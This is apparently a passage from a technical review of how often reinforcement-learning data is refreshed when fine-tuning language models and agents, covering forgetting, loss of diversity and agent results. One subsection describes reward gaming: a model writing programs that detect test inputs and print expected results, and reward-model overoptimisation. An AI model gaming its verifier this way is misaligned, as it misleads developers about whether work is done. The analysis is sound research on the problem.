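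The smaller differences in these tables may be unreliable. Tian and colleagues evaluated each model every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the test benchmarks themselves. This raises all the scores somewhat and can hide a decline late in training. They also report no repeated training runs, so a half-point difference could easily be noise. The drop of 4 to 9 points for plain GRPO, which appeared on all five models, is much harder to explain as noise.

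### Three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested a simpler kind of round, in which the model trains only on its correct answers. A program generates the tasks. A typical task is to take a range of integers, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse their digits and report the median. The main comparison uses 73 such problems, each of which Qwen3-4B-Base solved one to seven times in eight attempts before this training. Training used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

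Single-round RFT sampled 192 answers per problem from the untrained model and trained on the correct ones. The iterated version drew the same number in three rounds of 64, each from the latest model, and continued training from the previous round's weights. GRPO sampled new answers at each of its 300 updates. The table gives accuracy on 300 held-out problems, first when the model always picks the most probable token and then when it samples at random. The trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

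| Training | Datasets | Rollouts | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| RFT, one round | 1 | 14,016 | 66.9 | 51.2 |
| RFT, three rounds | 3 | 14,016 | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| GRPO | 300 | 19,200 | 77.8 | 76.3 |

On the main measure, GRPO led single-round RFT by 10.9 points, and three rounds of RFT closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%. With random sampling, they closed almost the same share, 7.3 of 25.1 points. But a control run that rewarded GRPO only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3 under random sampling, so much of RFT's improvement on that measure could come from better formatting.

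The 3.2-point improvement is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, and evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also trained on more correct answers than the single-round version (7,828 versus 6,653) and made about 300 more updates, so fresher data may not account for the whole improvement. Chaudhry added this comparison after seeing the results of the main ones.

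GRPO's remaining lead of 7.7 points is much larger than the variation between machines, but it has several possible causes. GRPO learned from failures as well as successes, used a learning rate five times as high, and had 37% more rollouts. The extra rollouts are probably not the main cause, because GRPO still led single-round RFT by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of 100 problems, where both methods had 19,200 rollouts. Chaudhry tuned the single-round RFT runs and used a published recipe for GRPO unchanged, which should have favoured RFT, but the three-round version reused the single-round settings without further tuning.

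Single-round RFT did no better than the untrained model on the main measure. The experiment therefore compares GRPO with a weak form of RFT on one synthetic task, and provides little evidence about how many rounds a stronger method would need.

### Failed rollouts and the loss

The most obvious difference between the experiments is that the DPO and μ-GRPO datasets included failed rollouts, while Chaudhry's RFT datasets did not.

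| Experiment | Datasets in the run with few refreshes | Prompts | Rollouts used for training | Compared with frequent refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | one per 100 updates | about 257,000 | correct and incorrect | equal |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instructions | 150 | 1,000 | best and worst | equal or somewhat worse |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 | about 40,000 | correct and incorrect | equal on four of five models |
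| Chaudhry | 3 | 73 | correct only | 7.7 points worse |

Failed rollouts can't be the whole explanation, though, because filtered training came close to GRPO in two 2025 papers that Chaudhry cites. According to Chaudhry's summary, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, by Xiong, Yao and others, found that training only on correct rollouts was competitive with GRPO. *RL in Name Only?*, by Samineni and others, argues that under common modelling assumptions GRPO reduces to a filtered, iterative form of SFT, and reports that a version using both correct and incorrect rollouts performs similarly to GRPO. Both papers sampled from the current policy at every iteration, and the first drew its prompts from about 860,000 problems.

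These results suggest that leaving out failures does little harm when the data is always fresh. It may do more harm when a dataset has to last for hundreds of updates, because once the model matches a fixed set of successes, SFT brings no further improvement until the next refresh. Training on failures can still improve the model at that point, provided that the loss stops lowering their probability before this damages the model. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments varied both the refresh interval and the use of failures.

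The methods that trained on old failures all limit the updates from those failures in some way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* multiplies the update for a failed rollout by the ratio of its current to its original probability, capped at 1. The ratio covers the whole rollout, so if one token has become 100,000 times less probable and the others have not changed, the update is negligible. μ-GRPO removes the same case with its threshold. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on old rollouts for grade-school word problems, plain REINFORCE made the model much worse and PPO stopped improving, while the tapered version kept improving and also beat DPO.

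DPO has a weaker limit built in. Its gradient for a pair is proportional to

σ(−βΔ),

where Δ is how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the good and the bad answer, relative to the reference. This factor starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, as in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, it falls to about 0.05 once the gap has widened by 30 nats. With β = 0.01, as in their instruction-following runs, it is still 0.43 at that point. The slower fading could have contributed to the instability at an interval of 100, but the optimiser settings and the number of prompts differed too, and no experiment separated these causes.

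A method can also limit how strongly it pushes down incorrect answers without storing any probabilities. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a single dataset of its own answers to 6,068 difficult mathematics questions. After filtering, the dataset contained 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect answers. The loss raises p̄, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. Since ∇p̄ = p̄ ∇log p̄, the push on an incorrect answer shrinks in proportion to p̄, and because p̄ can't go below zero, the loss can't fall without limit.

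After 800 updates, the model's accuracy had risen from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to about one and a half problems and less than half a problem, though Lu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each. The model had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1-0528, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers expect training on one dataset to work best for models that are already strong. Their result shows that training on one fixed dataset can improve such a model, but they ran no continuous version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of continuous training this captures.

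### Why a few stale updates sometimes do more harm than a thousand

Other researchers have found harm at much shorter intervals than 1,024 updates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of rollouts. For GRPO and two of its variants, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 fell as the number of updates per batch rose. Their correction, which treats tokens that pass a statistical test as if they came from the current policy, raised accuracy at every interval but did not stop the decline.

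In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) found a smaller effect. They trained Qwen3-4B with data up to 4 or up to 16 updates old and measured accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems. Scores under the two limits differed by 1.0 point with GRPO and by 0.2 points with their own loss, which penalises each token for how far the policy moves on that token and the ones after it. These differences are small compared with the 12 to 14 points that all four runs gained over the untrained model.

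In a separate test, Bai and colleagues refreshed the generating policy only once every 64 updates and compared four losses on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training accuracy collapsed with two of the losses, although both weighted tokens by their probability ratios. It did not collapse with GRPO or the new loss. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates with the new loss and about 640 with GRPO. GRPO's slower progress fits the explanation that clipping discards useful information from old rollouts. The test also shows that the effect of a refresh interval depends on the loss.

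The loss probably also explains most of the apparent conflict between Li and colleagues and Tian and colleagues. Plain GRPO got worse with stale data in both experiments, and at 1,024 updates per dataset, only μ-GRPO and M2PO matched frequent refreshing. Li and colleagues' correction reduces errors in the token weights, but it doesn't drop failed rollouts that the current policy would no longer produce. Nobody has compared the two corrections directly, so this explanation is a conjecture.

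### Dataset size and the number of prompts

The amount of data per round differs even more than the losses do. Each dataset in the four-dataset runs of Tian and colleagues contained about 262,000 rollouts, compared with 4,672 before filtering in each of Chaudhry's three rounds. A larger dataset lets training go further before it has to reuse data. The main μ-GRPO runs used each rollout for only one update, whereas Chaudhry's RFT runs went through the correct answers four times.

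GRPO gained more than 10 points from the same 73 problems, so a small number of prompts does not by itself prevent learning. It may matter more when the data is fixed. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all get the same score contributes nothing, so as the model masters the easier problems, the remaining updates come from the harder ones. On the mixed-difficulty set of 100 problems, the share of groups that contributed nothing rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end. A fixed RFT dataset can't shift toward harder problems in this way. Hard problems made up a third of the same 100-problem set but accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the single-round dataset.

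The test scores fit this explanation. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the single-round RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO model trained on the 73 problems scored 52.7%. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per problem, or balancing the dataset by difficulty, might narrow the gap. A developer could do either while building the dataset, without extra rounds.

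Two further runs on Chaudhry's 73 problems would separate the main explanations. One would train only on correct answers but refresh the data 300 times, which would isolate the effect of ignoring failures. The other would use three datasets that include failures, with stored probabilities and a corrected loss. Until someone runs them, the 30% figure can't serve as a general estimate of what three rounds can achieve, because it comes from one simple method. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at least, the loss mattered more than the number of rounds. With four datasets, switching from standard GRPO to the corrected loss added 6.2 points, while going from one dataset to four with the corrected loss added 2.3.

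## Forgetting, lost diversity and reward gaming under repeated rounds

On-policy reinforcement learning raises accuracy on the training task, but it also tends to preserve a model's other skills, narrow the range of its outputs, lead it to exploit mistakes in the verifier and change the length of its answers. In the experiments below, a few rounds were enough to preserve other skills and narrow the outputs. There is less evidence on verifier exploitation and answer length, and much of it comes from runs that refreshed their data far more often.

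### Forgetting other skills

Training on a new task often damages abilities that the task doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) measured it on four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on one task at a time: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Then they tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on MATH problems and two safety benchmarks.

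Every run in the main comparison lasted two epochs, or passes through the training prompts. Ordinary SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and only the correct ones were used. GRPO generated new answers for every update. The table gives the average accuracy loss on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models.

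| Model | Training | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training on one self-generated dataset therefore gave little protection against forgetting outside the instruction task. Learning less doesn't explain how GRPO avoided forgetting. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, GRPO gained 60.4 points on arithmetic and 14.6 on knowledge, compared with 25.5 and 11.1 for SFT, though SFT gained more on instructions.

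Chen and colleagues then regenerated the self-SFT data at the start of every epoch, which turns it into rejection-sampling fine-tuning in rounds. They trained Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the instruction and knowledge tasks until the models matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with mild forgetting or none. If each round used five answers per prompt, as self-SFT did, it had at most about 500 updates, roughly as many as each run in the three-run example. A developer could commit to each of these datasets in advance and still keep most of this benefit of on-policy training.

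The stopping rule may have helped, because the runs in rounds ended once they reached the target accuracy, while the others always completed two epochs, and forgetting can build up late in training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a public collection of reasoning data and tracked its average score on six benchmarks outside that domain. That average fell from 55.3 at its best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end, while mathematics scores rose. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 54.6. They also tried many starting checkpoints on a card-arithmetic task, where reinforcement learning restored the lost performance only from a middle range of them.

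Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute forgetting to the distance a policy moves, measured as

E[KL(π_0‖π)], averaged over prompts from the new task,

where π_0 is the starting policy. On a toy image task, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method. For a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the figure was 71%. Many different policies can solve a new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby one, because it strengthens outputs that the model already produces, whereas SFT on someone else's answers pulls the model towards those answers however far away they are. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained only on correct rollouts but sampled them from the current policy, the model retained its skills about as well as with GRPO. Learning from failures was therefore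 unnecessary for this effect.

They also prove that filtering a policy's own rollouts for correctness yields, of all policies that are always correct, the one closest to the original. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π_0), which predicted forgetting almost as well on the toy task. One perfect round of filtered SFT would produce this policy, so in theory a single self-generated dataset should protect other skills just as well as reinforcement learning does. The losses in the table probably come from imperfect fitting. Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting under self-SFT, but the model had still not reached the target accuracy after ten epochs.

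Distance explains only part of the forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' runs on the two small models, it correlated with forgetting at only 0.52. On the knowledge task, self-SFT moved the small Llama less than ordinary SFT did (a divergence of 39 compared with 48) but reduced its accuracy on other tasks more. Shenfeld and colleagues also left out online training on slightly old data, the case that matters most for repeated rounds.

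Frequent refreshing doesn't always protect other skills. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on chatbot requests with a refresh at every update, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. They scored responses with a reward model, while the forgetting studies above rewarded correct answers, which may explain the difference. Training on a single self-generated dataset, meanwhile, sometimes does no visible harm. Chaudhry's single-round RFT models improved on GSM8K, which they had not trained on, from 88.0% to between 90.9% and 91.9%. The three-round version reached 92.1% and the GRPO models about 93%. GSM8K is similar to the training task, though, so this is a weak test of forgetting.

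### Losing variety

Entropy measures how varied a model's next-token choices are. It equals −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over all possible tokens v, where π(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged it over the tokens in their rollouts. In the mathematics runs, this average fell substantially with GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO, even though average answer length stayed stable. It fell less in the instruction-following runs. The researchers tried adding an entropy bonus to the DPO loss, but found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout training.

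Entropy did not fall in the offline run, but it was measured on rollouts that all came from the starting model, so they would look equally varied however narrow the trained model had become. Detecting a change would have required new samples from the trained model. These runs therefore show that refreshing the data less often doesn't prevent the loss of variety, but they don't show how training on a single dataset affects it.

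Experiments with only a few rounds also found a loss of diversity. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tracked how many different solutions a model produced during expert iteration on grade-school word problems. Diversity rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy was improving fastest, and fell in later rounds while accuracy rose slowly. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran iterative SFT, iterative DPO and a method that alternated the two, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy levelled off after four or five iterations. As accuracy rose, solutions became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined.

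*DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary iterative self-improvement with a version designed to preserve diversity. The ordinary version scored lower on six measures of diversity in every iteration, and the gap widened. This is weaker evidence that the ordinary version lost diversity, since the other version could have become more diverse instead.

Perfect filtering removes wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, but sampling a limited number of answers can still make the correct ones less varied. Suppose an unusual but correct method makes up 1% of a model's answers to a problem. A dataset built from 64 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no example of the method, and training on that dataset may make it rarer still. Each new round adds another chance of losing it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing the method is below 0.01%, so a developer who runs a few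 very large rounds should lose less variety this way than one who runs many small ones.

Variety also affects how many problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts. Chaudhry tested this on 100 problems. The table shows the percentage of these that each model trained on the 73 selected problems solved at least once.

| Training | Datasets | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.3 | 98.0 |
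| RFT, one round | 1 | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| RFT, three rounds | 3 | 85.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO | 300 | 92.7 | 96.7 |

All the trained models did better than the untrained one with eight attempts, and GRPO did best, but none did better with 64. Training mostly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, whether there were one, three or 300 refreshes. But the untrained model had already solved 98 of the 100 problems, so the test had almost no room to show a new ability. The small declines are also within the uncertainty of a 100-problem sample.

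### Selecting a verifier's mistakes

Further rounds gradually correct for a verifier's random mistakes, as in the two-lever example, but not for systematic ones, because the same faulty program passes every time.

A model might solve a programming task once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 1,000 attempts write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results. The filter keeps both kinds of program. A model that fits the filtered data exactly would then cheat on 91% of its attempts at this task after a single round. Further rounds would leave that share unchanged, since everything the model writes for the task would pass. But they could spread the trick, because a model that learns to cheat on one hard task may try it on others, and the next dataset would then include those successes.

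With graded scores, the share of outputs that cheat on the original task can keep growing. If a cheating program gets the top score, best-of-8 selection raises its share of the outputs from 0.1% to 98% in four rounds, exactly as it would for a correct answer.

When the verifier is a reward model, this problem is called overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but quality as people would judge it improves only for a while and then often declines. Human ratings in the ReST translation experiments suggest that two datasets may be enough to reach this decline.

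Developers can respond by collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model between rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model's scores determined the better answer in each pair. A much smaller proxy reward model learned from these preferences, and PPO then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

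In the first round, the proxy score and the gold score drifted far apart. Once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point, the gold score collapsed and became negative. The results of later rounds depended on the starting weights:

| Round | Restarting from the same fine-tuned model | Continuing from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | gap between proxy and gold narrows | policy overoptimises again |
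| 3 | gap narrows further, gains begin to level off | average gold score never exceeds zero |
| 4 | gold score stays positive beyond 200 nats, small gap remains | average gold score never exceeds zero |

The restarting runs in the table trained each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far, while the continuing runs used only a sample of them. This doesn't explain the difference in results, because restarted policies also improved in every round when Wolf and colleagues used sampled preferences for them too. Restarting therefore protected better against reward gaming, although it also makes a chain of runs hard to see in a register of weights.

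The experiment has limited bearing on fixed datasets, because PPO generated new rollouts throughout each round and none of these runs would pass the commitment rule. The policies also moved much further than a few rounds of selection would in theory move them. Four rounds of best-of-8 move a policy by at most 7.3 nats if training exactly reproduces the distribution of winning samples, although real fine-tuning can drift further. A direct test would train on one committed dataset per round against an unchanged reward model and record both scores after each round. The ReST experiments come closest, but they stopped after two datasets.

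### Longer and shorter answers

Reward models often favour long answers, so a policy can easily exploit length. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, answers generally grew longer over training, both with a refresh at every update and in the semi-online runs, which used 150 or 300 datasets. To account for this, the researchers adjusted the reward for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

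In mathematics, answers sometimes became much shorter instead. At the start of training, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so the preference pairs tended to favour short answers. When online DPO kept the starting model as its reference throughout, the policy's answers became excessively short and its validation reward fell. When the researchers updated the reference along with the generating model, training remained stable and answers gradually became longer.

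In Chaudhry's experiment, a few rounds of RFT had no comparable effect on length. On a set of harder problems, 13.0% of the untrained model's answers reached the 4,352-token limit, compared with 14.8% after one round of RFT, 15.0% after three and 34.8% after GRPO. Answers that reached the limit counted as wrong, so the RFT models trained only on answers that ended in time. As with accuracy, the experiment can't show how much of GRPO's increase came from its more frequent refreshing. Neither Chaudhry nor Lanchantin and colleagues measured length over three or four rounds of preference training, the setting with infrequent refreshing in which a biased reward model would have the most opportunity to lengthen answers.

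## Evidence from planning, robots and software agents

The controlled comparisons of refresh schedules used tasks with a single answer, but the rule is meant for agents, whose early actions determine which situations they face later. Training in rounds has greatly improved agents in planning puzzles, on robots and in simulated apps. In the most direct comparison with online reinforcement learning, repeated rounds matched GRPO but achieved only about 60% of the gain of a better online method. In software repair, the main exception, one round of training on an agent's own successes helped little or did harm, and several of the best results depended on data from a stronger model.

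### Five generations of planners

Corrêa and colleagues proved that SFT on valid outputs is a case of REINFORCE, and they tested repeated rounds of this training on three kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In Rovers, it directs Mars rovers that take samples and photographs. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a walled grid, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

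Each domain had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty. Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, attempted all of them, and a program kept the attempts that contained a working plan. Each new generation trained on the valid attempts of all earlier generations. If a task had several valid attempts, the researchers kept only the one with the shortest plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

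| Domain | Base | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 148.6 | 142.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 206.6 | 192.3 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 196% |

The first three generations account for about 95% of the gain in Blocksworld, all of it in Rovers and 74% in Sokoban. The models also became more consistent. In Rovers, the number of tasks that all three runs solved rose from 1 to 105.

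The base model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. When two generations solved the same task, their plans often had the same length, which suggests that the longer plans came from harder tasks rather than padding. Corrêa and colleagues ran up to ten generations. Progress slowed after the fifth, but they saw no sign of the collapse that can follow when models train repeatedly on unfiltered output.

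Selecting valid attempts produced most of the improvement. In a Blocksworld control that also kept invalid attempts, the fifth generation solved 79.3 tasks, even though it trained on 4,017 attempts rather than the 356 used with selection. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to better knowledge of the planning language and more reliable instruction following.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the model on the same tasks it was trained on, to study how far it can improve on a fixed set of problems, so some of the gain could be memorisation. The model memorised less than one might expect, though. The fifth Blocksworld generation had trained on working plans for 356 tasks but solved only 154, so it failed at least 200 tasks whose solutions were in its training data. Training therefore fell far short of the perfect fit that would, in theory, make one round enough.

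The experiment has no online arm and no run that samples the base model five times per task and trains once, so it can't separate the benefit of extra rounds from that of extra rollouts. The starting weights are also unclear, because the main text describes fine-tuning each generation from the previous one, while the appendix describes returning to the base model every time. If the appendix is right, gains passed from one generation to the next only through the selected text.

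### Users as the verifier

Corrêa and colleagues meant the experiment to mimic ordinary product releases, in which users publish the outputs that work and the developer trains the next model on text from the web. The experiment kept the shortest plans because users are more likely to reuse a simple solution than a clumsy one. Corrêa and colleagues cite the example of GPT-3.5, whose training data included web text from after the release of GPT-3.

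In this chain, users unknowingly act as the verifier. The developer can't inspect the implicit reward they provide or check whether it conflicts with the model's safety training. If the users share a bias, it can build up over generations of models. A regulator who defined reinforcement learning by the developer's intentions would miss this case, but defining it by its effect might mean including any company that trains on recent web text.

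The strength of the effect in practice is unknown. The experiment used an exact checker and the same tasks in every generation, whereas real users publish a small, unreliable selection, which the developer mixes with much other text.

### Robots that practise and retrain

Robot time is expensive, so robotics researchers have reason to reuse every recorded attempt. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to stack irregular blocks. Ten robots first collected about 330,000 attempts while a policy learned online, and that policy levelled off at 26% success. The researchers then stopped collecting and trained new networks on the recorded attempts. The best of these networks reached 92%. Testing the new networks on the robots yielded another 70,000 attempts, and further training on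 all 400,000 raised success to 96%.

The researchers attribute the jump from 26% to 92% mainly to having all the data available from the start of training. They could also try larger networks in the offline phases, which used off-policy reinforcement learning and so learned from failures too. The jump is therefore not the effect of one round of filtered SFT. Both offline phases would pass the commitment rule, but the first collection would not.

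The company Physical Intelligence has since improved robots without an online phase. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the target task. In each round, the robots attempted the task, people labelled every attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts a person took over to correct mistakes. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Its predictions determined whether each action got the label "positive" or "negative", and the policy trained on all the actions with the label as an extra input. When the policy controlled the robot, the software always supplied "positive".

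This method learns from failures without lowering their probability, so it avoids the instability that old failures can cause under REINFORCE. It uses an ordinary supervised loss on a fixed dataset.

Training to fold T-shirts and shorts used two rounds of 300 attempts each, on four robots and without human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased speed. Over both rounds, the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter test with one shirt and 600 attempts per round, two rounds raised the success rate to 97%.

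Box assembly was harder. Each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. With only one round, the developer would have ended up with a slower robot. But the second round trained on data from both rounds, so the improvement could have come from more data rather than from a better policy collecting it.

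Amin and colleagues restarted every round from the pre-trained checkpoint, which they found useful for preventing drift. They say they chose rounds over a fully online loop for convenience. They also trained PPO on the same recorded data and got much worse results, but this is little evidence about online PPO, which would have collected its own data.

### Rounds against online training on the same tasks

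The most direct comparison comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) compares several ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model on 72 tasks from 24 scenarios. One of these is LOOP, the paper's own variant of PPO.

| Training | Source of the data | Test tasks completed (%) |
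|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.2 |
| RFT, one round | starting model | 47.9 |
| Expert iteration | latest model, once per round | 58.3 |
| GRPO | current policy | 58–59 |
| LOOP | online | 71.3 |

One round of RFT achieved 27% of LOOP's gain, and repeated rounds (expert iteration) achieved 60%. Expert iteration did almost as well as GRPO, however, so whether repeated rounds can replace online reinforcement learning depends on which online method they are compared with. GRPO trailed LOOP by about as much as expert iteration did, which suggests that the algorithm mattered at least as much as the refresh schedule. Expert iteration also discarded failures, and the comparison includes no version that kept them.

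Online methods have improved since then. By February 2026, the method in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) had brought a 14-billion-parameter model to 86.9% on AppWorld's standard test set, using only a reward for the final outcome. That model came from a newer family and could take more steps per task, so training doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, repeated rounds of fixed-dataset training would now need a much higher score to match online methods.

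Some developers combine the two approaches. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates phone screens, trained through repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning. Each round's dataset mixes the latest model's filtered rollouts with new trajectories, some from human annotators. The filtered rollouts bring the success rate on a single attempt closer to the success rate over N attempts, and the new trajectories raise the success rate over N attempts. These effects fit Chaudhry's finding that training on a model's own answers mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

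### Software agents and stronger teachers

In research on software agents, "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" often means training a smaller model on successful trajectories sampled from a stronger, often proprietary one. *CodeScout* (2026) describes many earlier projects this way. *SWE-smith* (2025), for instance, used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the stronger model. The smaller model never learns from its own attempts in this setup, so its results aren't evidence about repeated self-training.

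*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources of data directly. Its agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had already learned from Claude's trajectories. In the self-training arm, each agent attempted a few thousand repair tasks three times and trained on the attempts that passed the tests. The smaller agent improved little, if at all, and the larger one became much worse.

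Mixed trajectories, in which the agent starts the task and a stronger model takes over at a random turn, worked far better. Training used only the stronger model's part. With 961 such trajectories and 2,000 written entirely by the stronger model, the larger agent's score rose from 31.2% to 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks. When training also included the agent's own part of the mixed trajectories, the score was only 31.8%.

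One reason is that tests check only the final program, not the steps that led to it, so an agent can read the same file dozens of times and still pass. Lauffer and colleagues removed trajectories with such loops from the mixed data. These made up less than 4% of the larger agent's set, but leaving them in lowered its score to 36.4%. Loops can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's own trajectories did harm even after the same filtering.

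The result suggests that filtered self-training is not always safe for agents, but it covers only one round of one simple method. Lauffer and colleagues did not test online reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and it might also have done harm.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, did include online reinforcement learning. Their main method repeats a cycle in which the agent and a 30-billion-parameter teacher take turns at random within a task. The teacher also provides the action it would take at every step, and the agent trains on those actions. The teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, excluding 34 that did not run on the researchers' system.

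| Training | Who wrote the outputs | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | agent | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful trajectories | teacher | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | agent, guided by the teacher's probabilities | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Repeated teacher labelling | teacher, in situations the agent helped create | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Teacher labelling could satisfy the commitment rule in every cycle, and it easily beat GRPO. However, GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the teacher-based methods had 2,338 available. GRPO also had no teacher, and it learns little from a weak agent that usually fails.

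The advantage of repeated labelling over SFT on the teacher's trajectories grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. If it has trained only on the teacher's trajectories, an early mistake can take it into situations it has never seen, and the worst-case number of mistakes grows as εT². Training in situations that the agent reaches reduces this to εT. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 25 mistakes compared with 0.5, ignoring constants. Developers therefore have a reason to refresh the data for long tasks, even when a teacher produces every training output.

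*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another software agent, which went through one phase of rejection fine-tuning and then more than 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. The first phase mainly taught the agent to interact correctly with its environment, and a developer could have hashed the data for that phase as a single dataset. The final agent solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper does not test whether three or ten large datasets could have replaced the reinforcement learning iterations.

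### Why slow environments favour large rounds

An agent's training time depends on its environment as well as on the model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to build machine-learning systems. Running an agent's code in this task can mean training another model, and one execution took nearly 200 seconds on average. Earlier researchers had mostly dealt with this delay by using SFT or rewards computed offline.

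An attempt with 20 such executions in sequence takes at least 67 minutes, however many computers the developer has. With a refresh at every update, 100 updates would require more than four and a half days of waiting for code to run. With three large rounds, the developer could run all the attempts in each round in parallel and wait about three hours and 20 minutes in total. Both approaches could use the same number of attempts, but the rounds would need many more computers at once.

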